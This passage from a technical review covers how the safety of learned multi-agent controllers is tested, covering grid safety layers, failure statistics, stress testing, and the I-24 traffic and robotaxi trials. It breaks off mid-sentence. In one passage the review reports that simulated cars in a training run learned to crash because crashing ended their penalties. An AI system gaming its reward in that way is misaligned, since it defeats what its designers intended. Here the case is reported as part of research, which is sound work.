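A safety layer is much like a run-time shield, but it usually works with continuous quantities. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025) design one for batteries and buildings that sell flexibility to the electricity market. The owners don't know the grid's layout, so a program learns from past measurements to predict the voltage at every bus from the agents' observations and joint action. The safety layer then finds the smallest change to the joint action that keeps all predicted voltages within their limits.

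Suppose the voltage at a bus is 1.03 and two batteries could each raise it by 0.02 by discharging at full power. Either battery could discharge fully on its own without exceeding the limit of 1.05, but together they would raise the voltage to 1.07. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of squared changes, is to halve both discharge rates, which gives 1.05.

This works only if the prediction is accurate. If each battery actually raises the voltage by 0.025, the corrected action produces 1.055. Mylonas and colleagues use a predictor that is linear in the actions so that a solver can find the best correction reliably, but real voltages don't respond exactly linearly. Like a central shield, the safety layer needs every agent's proposed action.

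### A central classifier for joint actions

Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, train a classifier to recognise unsafe joint actions. Their three agents control soft open points, electronic links that can move power between parts of a network. Each agent chooses its own action but observes the power entering or leaving the grid at every bus, so the agents depend on grid-wide data even without the classifier.

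A formula keeps each device within its own capacity. The voltages depend on all three devices, so the classifier scores their joint action. It was trained on earlier joint actions and whether each led to a violation. If the score is positive, the devices carry out the action. Otherwise, each agent replaces its proposed action with one from a second learned policy.

They tested the method, MADWMPG, on a 123-bus network with a narrow voltage band of 0.97 to 1.03. The agents acted every three minutes over eight days that the researchers had kept out of training. Violations occurred in 0.05% of test instances, and the largest was 0.004. The researchers also calculated a score that combines the size and frequency of violations:

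| Method | Violation score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| DDPG, no safety method | 35.010 |
| RCPO, Lagrange multiplier | 5.103 |
| TD3PG, no safety method | 4.571 |
| PID-λ, more responsive Lagrange multiplier | 0.076 |
| MADWMPG | 0.006 |

One multiplier method performed slightly worse than a method with no voltage safeguard, while the other came much closer to the new method's performance. The multiplier's design and tuning evidently matter a great deal.

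Hussain and colleagues also use the classifier's error rate to derive an upper limit on the probability of a violation. They assume that the classifier would approve every replacement action, but in operation it checks only the actions originally proposed. The true error rate is unknown and may rise if grid conditions change.

The classifier is optional after training, and using it increases the time the agents take to act from 6 to 11 milliseconds. It also puts a central component back into a decentralised scheme, so a broken link or a faulty classifier could affect all three devices. Without the classifier, nothing checks the joint action before the devices carry it out. The paper does not specify which version produced the test results, so they do not show how much safety the agents would lose without the classifier.

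### Checking the messages between agents

An agent can also cause a violation by acting on another agent's mistake. Bahi and Masrur (2026) study a chain of three learned agents in *GridAnchor*. The first forecasts demand and renewable output, the second estimates voltages, and the third sets battery power and renewable curtailment. Only the third is a language model, with just 0.83 million parameters. Bahi and Masrur trained the agents separately for different jobs, so the agents are not a MARL team.

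GridAnchor compares the agents' messages with measurements and a linear model of the grid. If a message looks wrong, the program replaces the suspect values and runs the later agents again. If the final action still looks unsafe, a safety layer corrects it.

The researchers deliberately inserted errors into the language model's messages on a simulated rural network with 99 buses. In the worst case without protection, a units or scale error raised the voltage to 1.067, and seven buses exceeded the limit of 1.05. With GridAnchor, the same step ended at 1.043. Over 16 test days, 0.07% of voltage readings across all buses and steps were outside the band without protection, compared with none under GridAnchor.

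Two simpler, conventional checks, combined with the same correction procedure, did almost as well as GridAnchor, leaving only 0.0002% of readings outside the band. A safety layer that corrected every action without checking messages also prevented all violations, but it curtailed 50.0 megawatt-hours of renewable energy, compared with 32.7 for GridAnchor. The main benefits of checking messages were therefore less wasted energy and the ability to identify which agent had failed. GridAnchor missed most outdated messages that were otherwise consistent, and flagged only 27% of the forecaster's own errors in demand.

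The experiment also shows how much a safety layer depends on good estimates. GridAnchor's safety layer keeps predicted voltages 0.0067 inside the limits to allow for errors. In a test without this margin, 0.014% of readings were outside the limits. The researchers first calculated a margin of 0.0017 using accurate voltage estimates, but it covered only a third of the errors at the steps where the safety layer intervened.

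### What standard test networks leave out

Researchers use standard networks so that others can repeat their experiments, but these networks simplify real grids. Feng and colleagues built their single-phase 13-bus network by dividing three-phase loads by three and leaving out a transformer. Researchers also often combine standard networks with data from other places. Huang and colleagues used charging records from California with Australian solar data and electricity prices on a standard 33-bus network. Hussain and colleagues applied Norwegian demand patterns to a 123-bus test network. Such combinations provide realistic variation, but they may miss local patterns, such as most cars on a street starting to charge at the same time.

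The simulators mostly calculate the voltage after the network has settled at each step, so they can't show whether the inverters' fast internal controls would disturb one another before then. Shi and colleagues also note that operators reconfigure real networks and that line properties vary with age, temperature and humidity. A learned voltage predictor or classifier may become inaccurate after such a change, and no one may notice until it lets an unsafe action through.

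Bahi and Masrur included noisy and missing measurements, but they used the same simulator to run the grid and to determine which messages counted as errors. A real grid could differ from both the simulator and the checks built from it. The study used no field measurements or hardware.

Most of these experiments also have few learned controllers and leave out many of the other devices that regulate voltage. Hussain and colleagues describe coordination with equipment that acts at different speeds as an open problem. A real line may combine learned controllers with inverters from several makers and older voltage regulators. Homeowners can also add more inverters at any time, which could make existing settings unstable.

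## Test statistics, fault injection and the search for rare failures

Much of the evidence so far comes from tests that found no failures. Zhang and colleagues' drones swapped places 32 times without a collision, and Wete and colleagues found no safety violations in 2,000 simulated cycles of a welding cell. How much such results prove depends on the number of trials and whether they were independent. When failures are too rare to wait for, engineers search for them in simulation or introduce faults on purpose.

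### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds in another. The probability of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

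p ≈ 3/N

By the rule of three, the 32 drone trials give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 9% on the failure rate, and the 2,000 simulated cycles give 0.15%. The drones' true failure rate may be much lower, but 32 trials are too few to establish that.

The rule also applies to hours of operation. Supporting a claim of at most one failure per million hours takes about three million failure-free hours. One device would need over 340 years to collect them, while 1,000 devices would need about four months. If one failure occurs, supporting the same claim takes about 4.7 million hours in total.

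*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this argument widely known for cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles can support a claim about the crash rate.

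Waymo's robotaxis have since driven distances of this order, but mostly while already carrying passengers, so developers must still rely partly on other evidence before release. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines such evidence with road testing through conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a few limited beliefs, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in a safety claim that those beliefs and the test record allow. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million clean miles to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million. Verifying a simple safety system could help justify the stronger starting belief.

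### A thousand cars in one blackout

Fleets collect miles quickly, but their cars share software and often face the same event, so their results are not independent. Suppose a power cut turns off every traffic light in a city, and all 1,000 cars in a fleet handle it without failing. If each car counted as an independent trial, the rule of three would put the probability of failure in a blackout below 0.3%.

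But the main danger may be a flaw that stops the whole fleet, and the city has tested for that only once. If q is the probability that a blackout triggers such a failure, the chance that a blackout passes without one is 1 − q. After one blackout without a failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on q is therefore 0.95, however many cars were on the road. Lowering the bound to 0.10 would take 29 blackouts without a failure, each different enough to count as a separate trial.

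Other failures lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the results of any two cars, N cars provide about as much information about the average failure rate as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent cars. For 1,000 cars, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the number to about 10. The correlation depends on the type of failure. Whether a car clips a kerb depends mostly on its own surroundings, but whether it waits for help from an overloaded control centre depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing.

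Shared causes also weaken backup systems. If two components fail independently, each in one trial in 1,000, both fail in one trial in a million. But if a tenth of each component's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together in about one trial in 10,000. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that using different types of sensor can reduce this dependence but not remove it, so a risk assessment has to model the failures jointly.

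Even successive trips by a single car may not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that difficult conditions can last for many trips, or an early error can corrupt the software's internal state and cause more errors. It also shows that a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few. One reason is that a long run without failures may reflect a long easy period, whereas isolated failures show that the system recovers.

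### When the software changes

A test record is evidence about the version of the software that was tested. Retraining can change a network's response to any input, including inputs it previously handled well. In a jointly trained team, retraining one controller also changes the behavior the others must respond to, so their test records become weaker evidence too.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old record an assessor can keep. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse. The least favourable beliefs consistent with this are:

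- an 89% chance that both versions meet the design goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers;
- a 10% chance that both are only at the limit of what is acceptable;
- a 1% chance that the old version is almost perfect but the new one is at the limit.

The old version's clean miles make it less likely that both versions are at the limit. They don't help rule out the last possibility, because an almost perfect old version would have produced the same record. After another 19 million clean miles with the new version, the three probabilities are about 95%, 4% and 1%, which is enough to support the claim.

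If the assessor is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version must drive about 170 million miles without a failure. The old version needed fewer miles because the assessor had a strong belief about its design, but knows only that the new version is probably no worse.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car whose software stays the same while the season changes. In the example, 14% of winter driving scenarios are difficult, compared with 9% in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The researchers leave software changes for future work.

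An assessor also needs detailed logs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a car's planned action, much like a shield. In one example, it makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor can't tell how many hazards the monitor missed. The paper shows that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Even with detailed logs, someone must reconstruct whether an overridden plan would have been safe, because the monitor's intervention changes what happens next.

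### Searching for the most likely failure

Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treats the search for failures as a reinforcement learning problem. The system under test stays fixed while a search program controls its surroundings, such as sensor noise and the movements of other road users, to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

Suppose a pedestrian hesitates (probability 1 in 10), then steps into the road (1 in 20) just as the car's sensor briefly misses them (1 in 50). This sequence has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The program would rank it above a crash in which a pedestrian sprints from behind a van, if that sprint has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000.

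The search produces a concrete failure to study, but not a failure rate. Many other sequences may also end in a crash, and the total probability of a crash is the sum of the probabilities of all such sequences. A search that finds no crash doesn't prove safety either, because it may have missed a sequence that leads to one.

Lee tested the method on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. He also developed a version that searches for situations in which one system fails and another does not. This is useful after a software update because it can find new weaknesses without repeating every old test. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. Its deep reinforcement learning program was more efficient than a tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

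The search program can also learn to produce useless failures. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that it tends to find crashes the car could not have avoided and to repeat the same type of crash. When they added knowledge about driving to its reward, it found a wider range of failures.

How often a fault causes failures matters, because fixing many faults that rarely do so may hardly improve safety. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) cites a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent far more failures than fixing several of these rare ones.

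### Making rare events common

Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate from simulations that contain far more danger than real traffic. The simulator makes dangerous events more common, and the calculation then gives each one less weight:

failure probability ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all runs that end in failure

Here n is the number of runs, P(x) is the natural probability of run x and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation.

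Suppose another driver runs a red light in one of every 100,000 junction crossings, and the tested car crashes in a fifth of those cases. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million crossings to produce 20 crashes. If the simulator makes drivers run the light in one of every 10 crossings, 1,000 crossings produce the same number. Each crash gets a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is 20 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or two crashes per million crossings, which is the correct rate and takes 10,000 times fewer simulated crossings to find.

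The altered simulation must still allow every type of failure that can occur naturally. If it never includes a pedestrian at night, weighting the results cannot account for crashes involving one.

In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues brought learned adversaries to this kind of testing by training simulated cars to challenge the car under test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Feng co-wrote, describes a recent version. At each moment, the program scores every nearby vehicle's possible manoeuvres by multiplying how likely a human driver is to make each one by how likely it is to cause a crash. It then makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the highest-scoring vehicle and leaves the others to drive naturally.

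The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), applies the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The researchers tested a single system among simulated human drivers rather than a jointly trained team. Over about 3,500 simulated laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

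The tests also found specific faults. In one roundabout, the car sometimes got stuck after planning a new path around another vehicle, a fault the developers later fixed. In another case, it stopped in a junction to let a vehicle pass because its prediction didn't account for the other vehicle's red light.

A crash every 330 miles or so is frequent enough for ordinary simulation to find. The method is more valuable for a car that is about as safe as a human driver, who crashes about once in 330,000 miles. But for such a car, even a small error in the simulated traffic could change the conclusion about its safety.

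### When the simulated drivers are wrong

Importance weights correct for the danger that engineers add on purpose, but not for errors in the model of ordinary driving. In the red-light example, if real drivers run the light three times as often as the model assumes, the estimate converges to a third of the true rate as engineers run more simulations.

*TeraSim* (2025), which describes the traffic simulator used in the Autoware tests, treats realistic traffic as necessary for estimating a crash rate. To produce realistic crashes, Liu and colleagues gave each simulated driver a small probability of briefly ignoring a nearby vehicle. They then adjusted the rates of different human errors until the mix of crashes resembled the mix in real records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data.

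This match is reassuring, but it concerns crashes in human traffic. People may behave differently around automated cars, for example by pushing in because they expect the car to brake. A simulator can also match the real crash rate despite errors that cancel out, such as simulated drivers who make too many mistakes but recover from them too well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simulating human drivers realistically over long periods remains difficult. They gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so its crash rate doesn't include crashes caused by failures of its sensors or perception software.

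Simulated drivers can also be unrealistic in the last seconds before a crash. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, compared two earlier crash generators with real crash records. Real drivers usually brake as a collision approaches, but the generated drivers mostly kept accelerating. A car tested against them would appear to crash too often, because in real traffic the other driver also tries to avoid the collision. If simulated drivers always braked in time, the car would appear to crash too rarely.

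The researchers' program, CrashSim, finds a similar real crash and uses it to guide a traffic model trained on ordinary driving. The simulated crashes were closer to real ones in both the drivers' reactions and the mix of crash types. The researchers generated over 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and five driving planners differed more in these than in ordinary traffic. Researchers can use such a collection to find which planner copes best with danger, but not to estimate how often any of them would crash on the road.

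Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper shows how to check a simulator against a limited number of real trials. The difference between the failure rates estimated from simulation and from real trials comes from random error in each estimate and from the simulator's bias. More runs reduce the random errors but not the bias.

In a worked example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The engineers want 95% confidence that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points, but the data give only 83% confidence. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%. The simulator passes only after the engineers improve it and its rate rises to 2.9%.

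They then run 50,000 simulations and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval covers only random error in the simulation. The check allowed a difference of 2 percentage points, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%. The problem is worse for rare failures because 500 real scenarios would probably contain none and could not reveal that the simulator was wrong.

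### Breaking one member of a group

In fault injection, engineers deliberately make a component fail and observe how the rest of the system responds. This can save a lot of testing. Suppose a robot's position sensor fails once in 10,000 hours. If engineers simulate this failure 300 times under realistic conditions and no collision follows, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the probability of a collision after such a failure. Multiplying this bound by the sensor's failure rate gives at most one collision per million hours from this cause. Showing this without fault injection would take three million hours of operation.

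The calculation needs the right fault rate and a realistic choice of faults. Tests that break one robot at a time provide little information about a software error that disables them all. Random fault rates do not describe deliberate interference, because an attacker can choose the time and the false data that do the most harm.

A small grid example shows how much the type of fault matters. Three identical inverters share one connection point, and each corrects 30% of the voltage error every second. They follow a fixed rule, but learned controllers that respond the same way near the target would behave like these inverters there.

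| Fault in one inverter | Error is multiplied each second by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | fast recovery |
| Stops adjusting | 0.4 | slower recovery |
| Corrects in the wrong direction | 0.7 | much slower recovery |
| Reads the error as eight times too large | −2 | growing swings |

Losing an inverter does less harm here than keeping one that acts on false data, and a stuck sensor is harder to notice. Suppose one inverter's sensor is stuck at a reading 0.04 below the target. That inverter keeps injecting more reactive power, and the other two keep absorbing more until each measures an error half as large and they cancel its effect. The voltage then settles at 0.02 above the target, well within the permitted band. When the faulty inverter reaches its limit, the other two bring the voltage back to the target, but this uses half their capacity. A test that measured only the voltage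 would record a pass, although the group is now less able to handle strong sun.

The message checks in Bahi and Masrur's simulated network had a similar weakness. They caught a scale error but missed most outdated messages that were otherwise consistent, which resemble readings from a stuck sensor.

Bahi and Masrur trained their three agents separately, and Ballotta and Talak tested late messages on robots that ran copies of one learned controller. Neither experiment shows how a jointly trained team with specialised roles would perform if one member broke down. Such a team may be more fragile, because each controller has learned to rely on its particular partners' behaviour.

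The Autoware tests show how badly a car can perform with unfamiliar partners when it expects them to follow the rules. When Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout, it didn't slow down for aggressive drivers until they entered its path, and this caused several crashes. In a separate set of predefined tests, 46% of the cases with a vehicle merging into the roundabout ended in a collision. The researchers deliberately chose many difficult cases, so this is not a crash rate for ordinary roundabouts.

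Developers can include faulty or aggressive partners in training, but this can make a controller too cautious. Suppose a car at a junction gains 1 point for going first and loses 1,000 for a crash. Going is worthwhile only if the other car fails to give way less than about once in 1,000 encounters. If the developers make the other car fail to give way in 1% of training encounters, so that there are enough failures to learn from, the first car will learn to wait every time, even if real drivers fail to give way only once in a million encounters. Importance weights can correct this, but the developers then need to know the real rate.

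Too much caution can also be dangerous. Autoware avoided every collision in tests where other vehicles cut in, but it overreacted in 81% of the cases. Liu and colleagues warn that a car that brakes earlier or harder than other drivers expect may be hit from behind.

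## Trials on real vehicles, robots and grids

Physical trials expose a learned controller to faulty sensors, late messages and people who don't behave like simulated ones. The teams running them usually keep a conventional controller or a human driver in place to prevent accidents. A good result is therefore evidence about the combined system, and it can be hard to tell how much the learned controller contributed. Some of the best-documented trials took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, and involved four cars in 2021, about 100 cars in 2022 and 67 electronic speed-limit signs from 2024.

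### Four cars in 2021

In dense traffic, a driver who brakes slightly can make the next driver brake harder, until cars further back stop completely. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow down gently, which weakens this wave of braking for everyone behind it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on a circular track with about 20 human drivers. One car cut fuel use by 20% to 40% by following FollowerStopper, a hand-written rule that required no learning.

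Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues (2024), in *From Sim to Real*, trained a neural network to do the same job. They recorded 772 kilometres of driving on I-24 and used the recordings to build a one-lane simulator, in which the first car replays a recorded drive, a car controlled by the network follows it, and simulated human drivers follow that car. The network takes as input its car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, and outputs an acceleration. Its reward falls with fuel use, sharp acceleration, and gaps that are too small or too large. The penalty for large gaps is needed because the car would otherwise save the most fuel by stopping.

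During training, the network learned to stay within 120 metres of the car in front, so it gained little experience of larger gaps. Beyond about 150 metres at high speed, it slowed down for no good reason. Such gaps do occur on real roads, for example when the car in front changes lanes. The radar also reports 250 metres when it loses sight of the car in front on a bend. The researchers therefore blended the network's command π with a fixed acceleration of 0.75 m/s²:

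a = (1 − c)π + 0.75c, where c = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 120)/10))

Here h is the gap in metres. The network has 95% of the influence at 90 metres, 50% at 120 metres and 5% at 150 metres. The researchers also capped the speed at 35 m/s and made the car brake if it would cover the measured gap in less than 6.5 seconds. FollowerStopper then checked the resulting speed command.

All these safeguards rely on the radar. If it misses a car and reports a gap of 250 metres, the formula makes the car with the learned controller accelerate. Even at 35 m/s, that car would take 7.1 seconds to cover 250 metres, so the braking rule would not trigger. In that situation the trial depended on the human drivers, who were told to switch the controller off if they had any doubt about it.

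The researchers tested the controller in stages before using it in heavy traffic. They first made a real car follow an imaginary one. Then a passenger read aloud the speeds the network chose while the driver tried to match them. Finally, the network controlled the car on a quiet stretch of road.

On 6 August 2021, a line of 11 cars made three trips along the motorway, with copies of the network controlling four of the cars. The speed of a controlled car closely matched a simulation of the same trip, but the gaps between cars differed when other drivers cut in or left the lane.

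The fuel results are less certain. In the original simulations, the network saved the controlled car 16% of its fuel and the whole line 10% on average. When the researchers simulated the network again using traffic recorded during the trial, the controlled car's fuel efficiency improved by 8%, with small gains for the cars behind. Both results come from simulation because the researchers couldn't measure the saving on the road. Traffic was also light that day, so the smaller saving doesn't show how much performance the network lost between simulation and the road.

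### A hundred cars in 2022

In November 2022, CIRCLES, a consortium of universities and companies, ran a much larger experiment during the morning rush hour. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, the consortium's overview, describes a two-layer system. A central program, the Speed Planner, sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network, and a local controller in each car determined how the car followed them. Only some of these local controllers were learned. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the cars had level 2 automation, which requires a human driver to supervise at all times.

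Jang and colleagues developed the learned controller for the Nissan Rogues, which made up most of the fleet. They trained it as a single agent in a simulation of one controlled car with 24 human drivers behind it. The cars on the road therefore ran copies of a controller that had never been trained to work with other copies of itself, and they did not communicate with one another directly.

In the first version, the reward penalised only fuel use and acceleration, and the simulated cars learned to crash because a crash ended the penalties. Adding a penalty for unsuitable gaps did not stop the crashes. They stopped after the researchers made several changes, including counting the fuel used by all the cars in the line and lengthening the simulated trips. The network then kept the largest gap it could, so the researchers added another small penalty for large gaps.

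The final network set the maximum speed and one of three following distances for the car's factory-fitted cruise control, which operated the accelerator and brakes to keep its distance from the car in front. The network's input showed only whether there was a car within about 80 metres, not how far away it was. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a learned controller can avoid collisions by itself.

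A further rule kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second, and always between 20 and 73 mph, which helps to prevent sudden jumps. On the first day, for example, the setting went to 59 mph when a car stopped. Under the final rule, a stationary car's setting would be 20 mph.

Server problems that week also caused a small common-cause failure, in which every car that relied on the Speed Planner lost current target speeds at the same time. On Wednesday, the planner's server was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday, it responded slowly or not at all because its queries needed more and more computing power. The cruise control and the human drivers remained as safeguards because they did not depend on the server. The team fixed the problem by storing recent results for reuse, and on Friday it ran the learned controller in 100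 cars.

### What the road measurements could establish

Before the experiment, Jang and colleagues simulated traffic in which 4% of the cars used the learned controller. The ranges in the table come from two versions of the Speed Planner.

| Simulated traffic | Miles per gallon without learned cars | Miles per gallon with learned cars | Fuel saved per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 | 34.6 | 3% |
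| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 | 46.0–49.2 | 17–23% |
| Free-flowing | 36.9 | 36.8 | none |

In another simulation based on congested I-24 traffic, miles per gallon rose by 9.1%. The 9% energy gain in the paper's conclusion comes from this simulation, not from road measurements.

Along 4.2 miles of motorway, 276 cameras recorded nearly every vehicle, producing about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, but no one could observe what the same traffic would have done without the controlled cars. Comparing days doesn't solve this. The learned controller did not run in the main fleet on Tuesday, for example, but bad weather that day could also have affected traffic. The paper's text also describes Friday's speeds as less varied than Tuesday's, while a caption describes them as more varied.

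The researchers instead compared vehicles at different distances behind a controlled car. Those close behind drove more slowly, varied their speed less and used less fuel on average. On Friday, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration in slower traffic was 10.23 within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres. This pattern is consistent with the cars smoothing traffic but doesn't prove that they did. The controlled cars followed set routes and lanes, so traffic near them may have differed for other reasons.

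Another weakness of the fuel measurement is that it is per second, not per kilometre, so some of the apparent saving could come from lower speeds alone. For example, a car that burns 0.9 grams per second at 18 m/s uses 10% less fuel per second than one that burns 1 gram per second at 20 m/s, but both burn 50 grams per kilometre.

The experiment was also far too short to measure crash risk. Roughly 80 to 100 cars with learned controllers drove for about three hours on each of three mornings, for a total of at most about 800 hours. Even at a constant 60 mph, that is less than 50,000 miles, while human drivers in the Michigan data crashed about once in 330,000 miles.

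*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories, reconstructed from nine weeks of the motorway's 2024 camera recordings, to study how much smoothing these waves could reduce emissions. The study did not put cars with learned controllers on the road, so it can't establish what the 2022 fleet achieved.

### A jointly trained team of speed-limit signs

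Since 8 March 2024, jointly trained controllers have been setting speed limits on 17 miles of the same motorway in each direction (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*). Every 30 seconds, the system chooses a limit between 30 and 70 mph for each of 67 overhead signs. One of the system's main purposes is to warn drivers about a queue by lowering the limit in steps as they approach it.

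The researchers trained eight agents together in a traffic simulator, with one shared network, and then installed copies for all 67 signs. Each agent receives the traffic speed and density near its own sign and the next one upstream. It also receives the speed limit chosen for the next sign downstream, because the program sets the signs in order from the downstream end. This avoids the problem at the junction, where neither car knows what the other is choosing. But one central system runs all the agents, so the deployment doesn't test decentralised execution on separate devices.

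Several fixed rules restrict the agents:

- As drivers approach a queue, the limit may fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. The program removes any choice that would break this rule before the agent acts, much like a pre-shield. If the sign at the queue shows 30, the three before it can show at most 40, 50 and 60.
- Another rule replaces some very low or very high limits with one close to the actual traffic speed.
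- No sign may exceed the maximum for its section of road.
- A single sign may not show a higher limit than the signs on both sides. The program would change 30, 60, 50 to 30, 30, 50.

The traffic control centre's software checks the limits again before posting them.

Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98% of the final decisions came from the policy without correction, a figure that covers all hours and excludes ten signs with a lower local maximum. During the eastbound afternoon rush hour, when the decisions matter more, the share was 86.6%. Both percentages count choices made after the program had removed the forbidden options, so they don't show how often the network would have broken the 10 mph rule on its own.

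The researchers also compared the observations that agents received in simulation and on the road. The simulated observations differed more from the real ones than they did between simulated runs, or than the real ones did between days. The researchers argue that the low correction rate shows the policy copes well with this mismatch. But the corrections mainly enforce rules about what the signs may display, so their rate doesn't show whether drivers slowed down in time or had fewer crashes.

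*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) covers six months of operation, in which the system made about 35 million decisions affecting 28 million trips. It uses the motorway's camera data to assess how well the signs warned drivers in advance, which is closer to a test of safety.

Human drivers are the most important safeguard in this system. The signs only display speed limits, and the training simulator assumed that just 5% of drivers would comply with them. One bad decision is therefore unlikely to cause a crash directly. For the same reason, millions of decisions provide little evidence about how a learned multi-agent controller would perform if it drove the cars. The decisions also aren't independent trials, because all the signs share one network and one central system.

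### Model cars, drones, warehouses and grids

Researchers can give learned controllers more direct control when a collision would do little harm. *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (2019) describes tests with model cars in a 1:25-scale laboratory city. Motion-capture cameras tracked the cars, and a central computer calculated their routes and target speeds. A learned policy replaced the usual speed rule in some of the cars.

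Zhang and colleagues summarise two such experiments, which transferred policies from simulation to model cars. In a roundabout, adding random noise during training reduced travel time by 5%. Training against deliberately difficult disturbances worked even better. These results suggest that varied training helps controllers cope with real hardware, but motion capture removes many of the sensing errors that cars face on real roads. The Crazyflie flights had a similar limitation because a laptop ran the controller for every drone.

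The warehouse evidence on Amazon's DeepFleet concerns traffic prediction and routing. Accurate forecasts don't show that learned controllers could steer the robots safely, because a poor forecast might send robots down a congested aisle, while a poor motion command could make them collide.

The learned voltage controllers discussed earlier ran only in simulation. The three-day trial at the industrial heat and power plant used real equipment, and the savings seen in simulation disappeared. That trial had only one learned controller, so it provides no evidence about coordination. Marzari and colleagues attribute the limited use of reinforcement learning in high-stakes settings to the lack of rigorous guarantees. A voltage control trial would also need several inverters on the same line, because testing one can't show how they act together.

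## What robotaxi fleets have shown on public roads

Robotaxi companies have put far more automated cars on public roads than the I-24 trials did. Alphabet's Waymo has about 3,000 cars in the United States, and Baidu's Apollo Go operates in cities across China. The cars within each fleet are nearly identical and have no human at the wheel. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But on some evenings, many cars in each company's fleet have stopped in traffic for a shared reason, and crash statistics barely reflect those events.

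### Crashes per mile

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their injury crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
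| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The bottom row corresponds to about 180 injury crashes, whereas human drivers would have had just over 1,000. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of 58.

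The comparison is difficult because the two sets of records differ. US regulators require Waymo to report even minor contact, while the human figures come from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo makes the figures more comparable in several ways:

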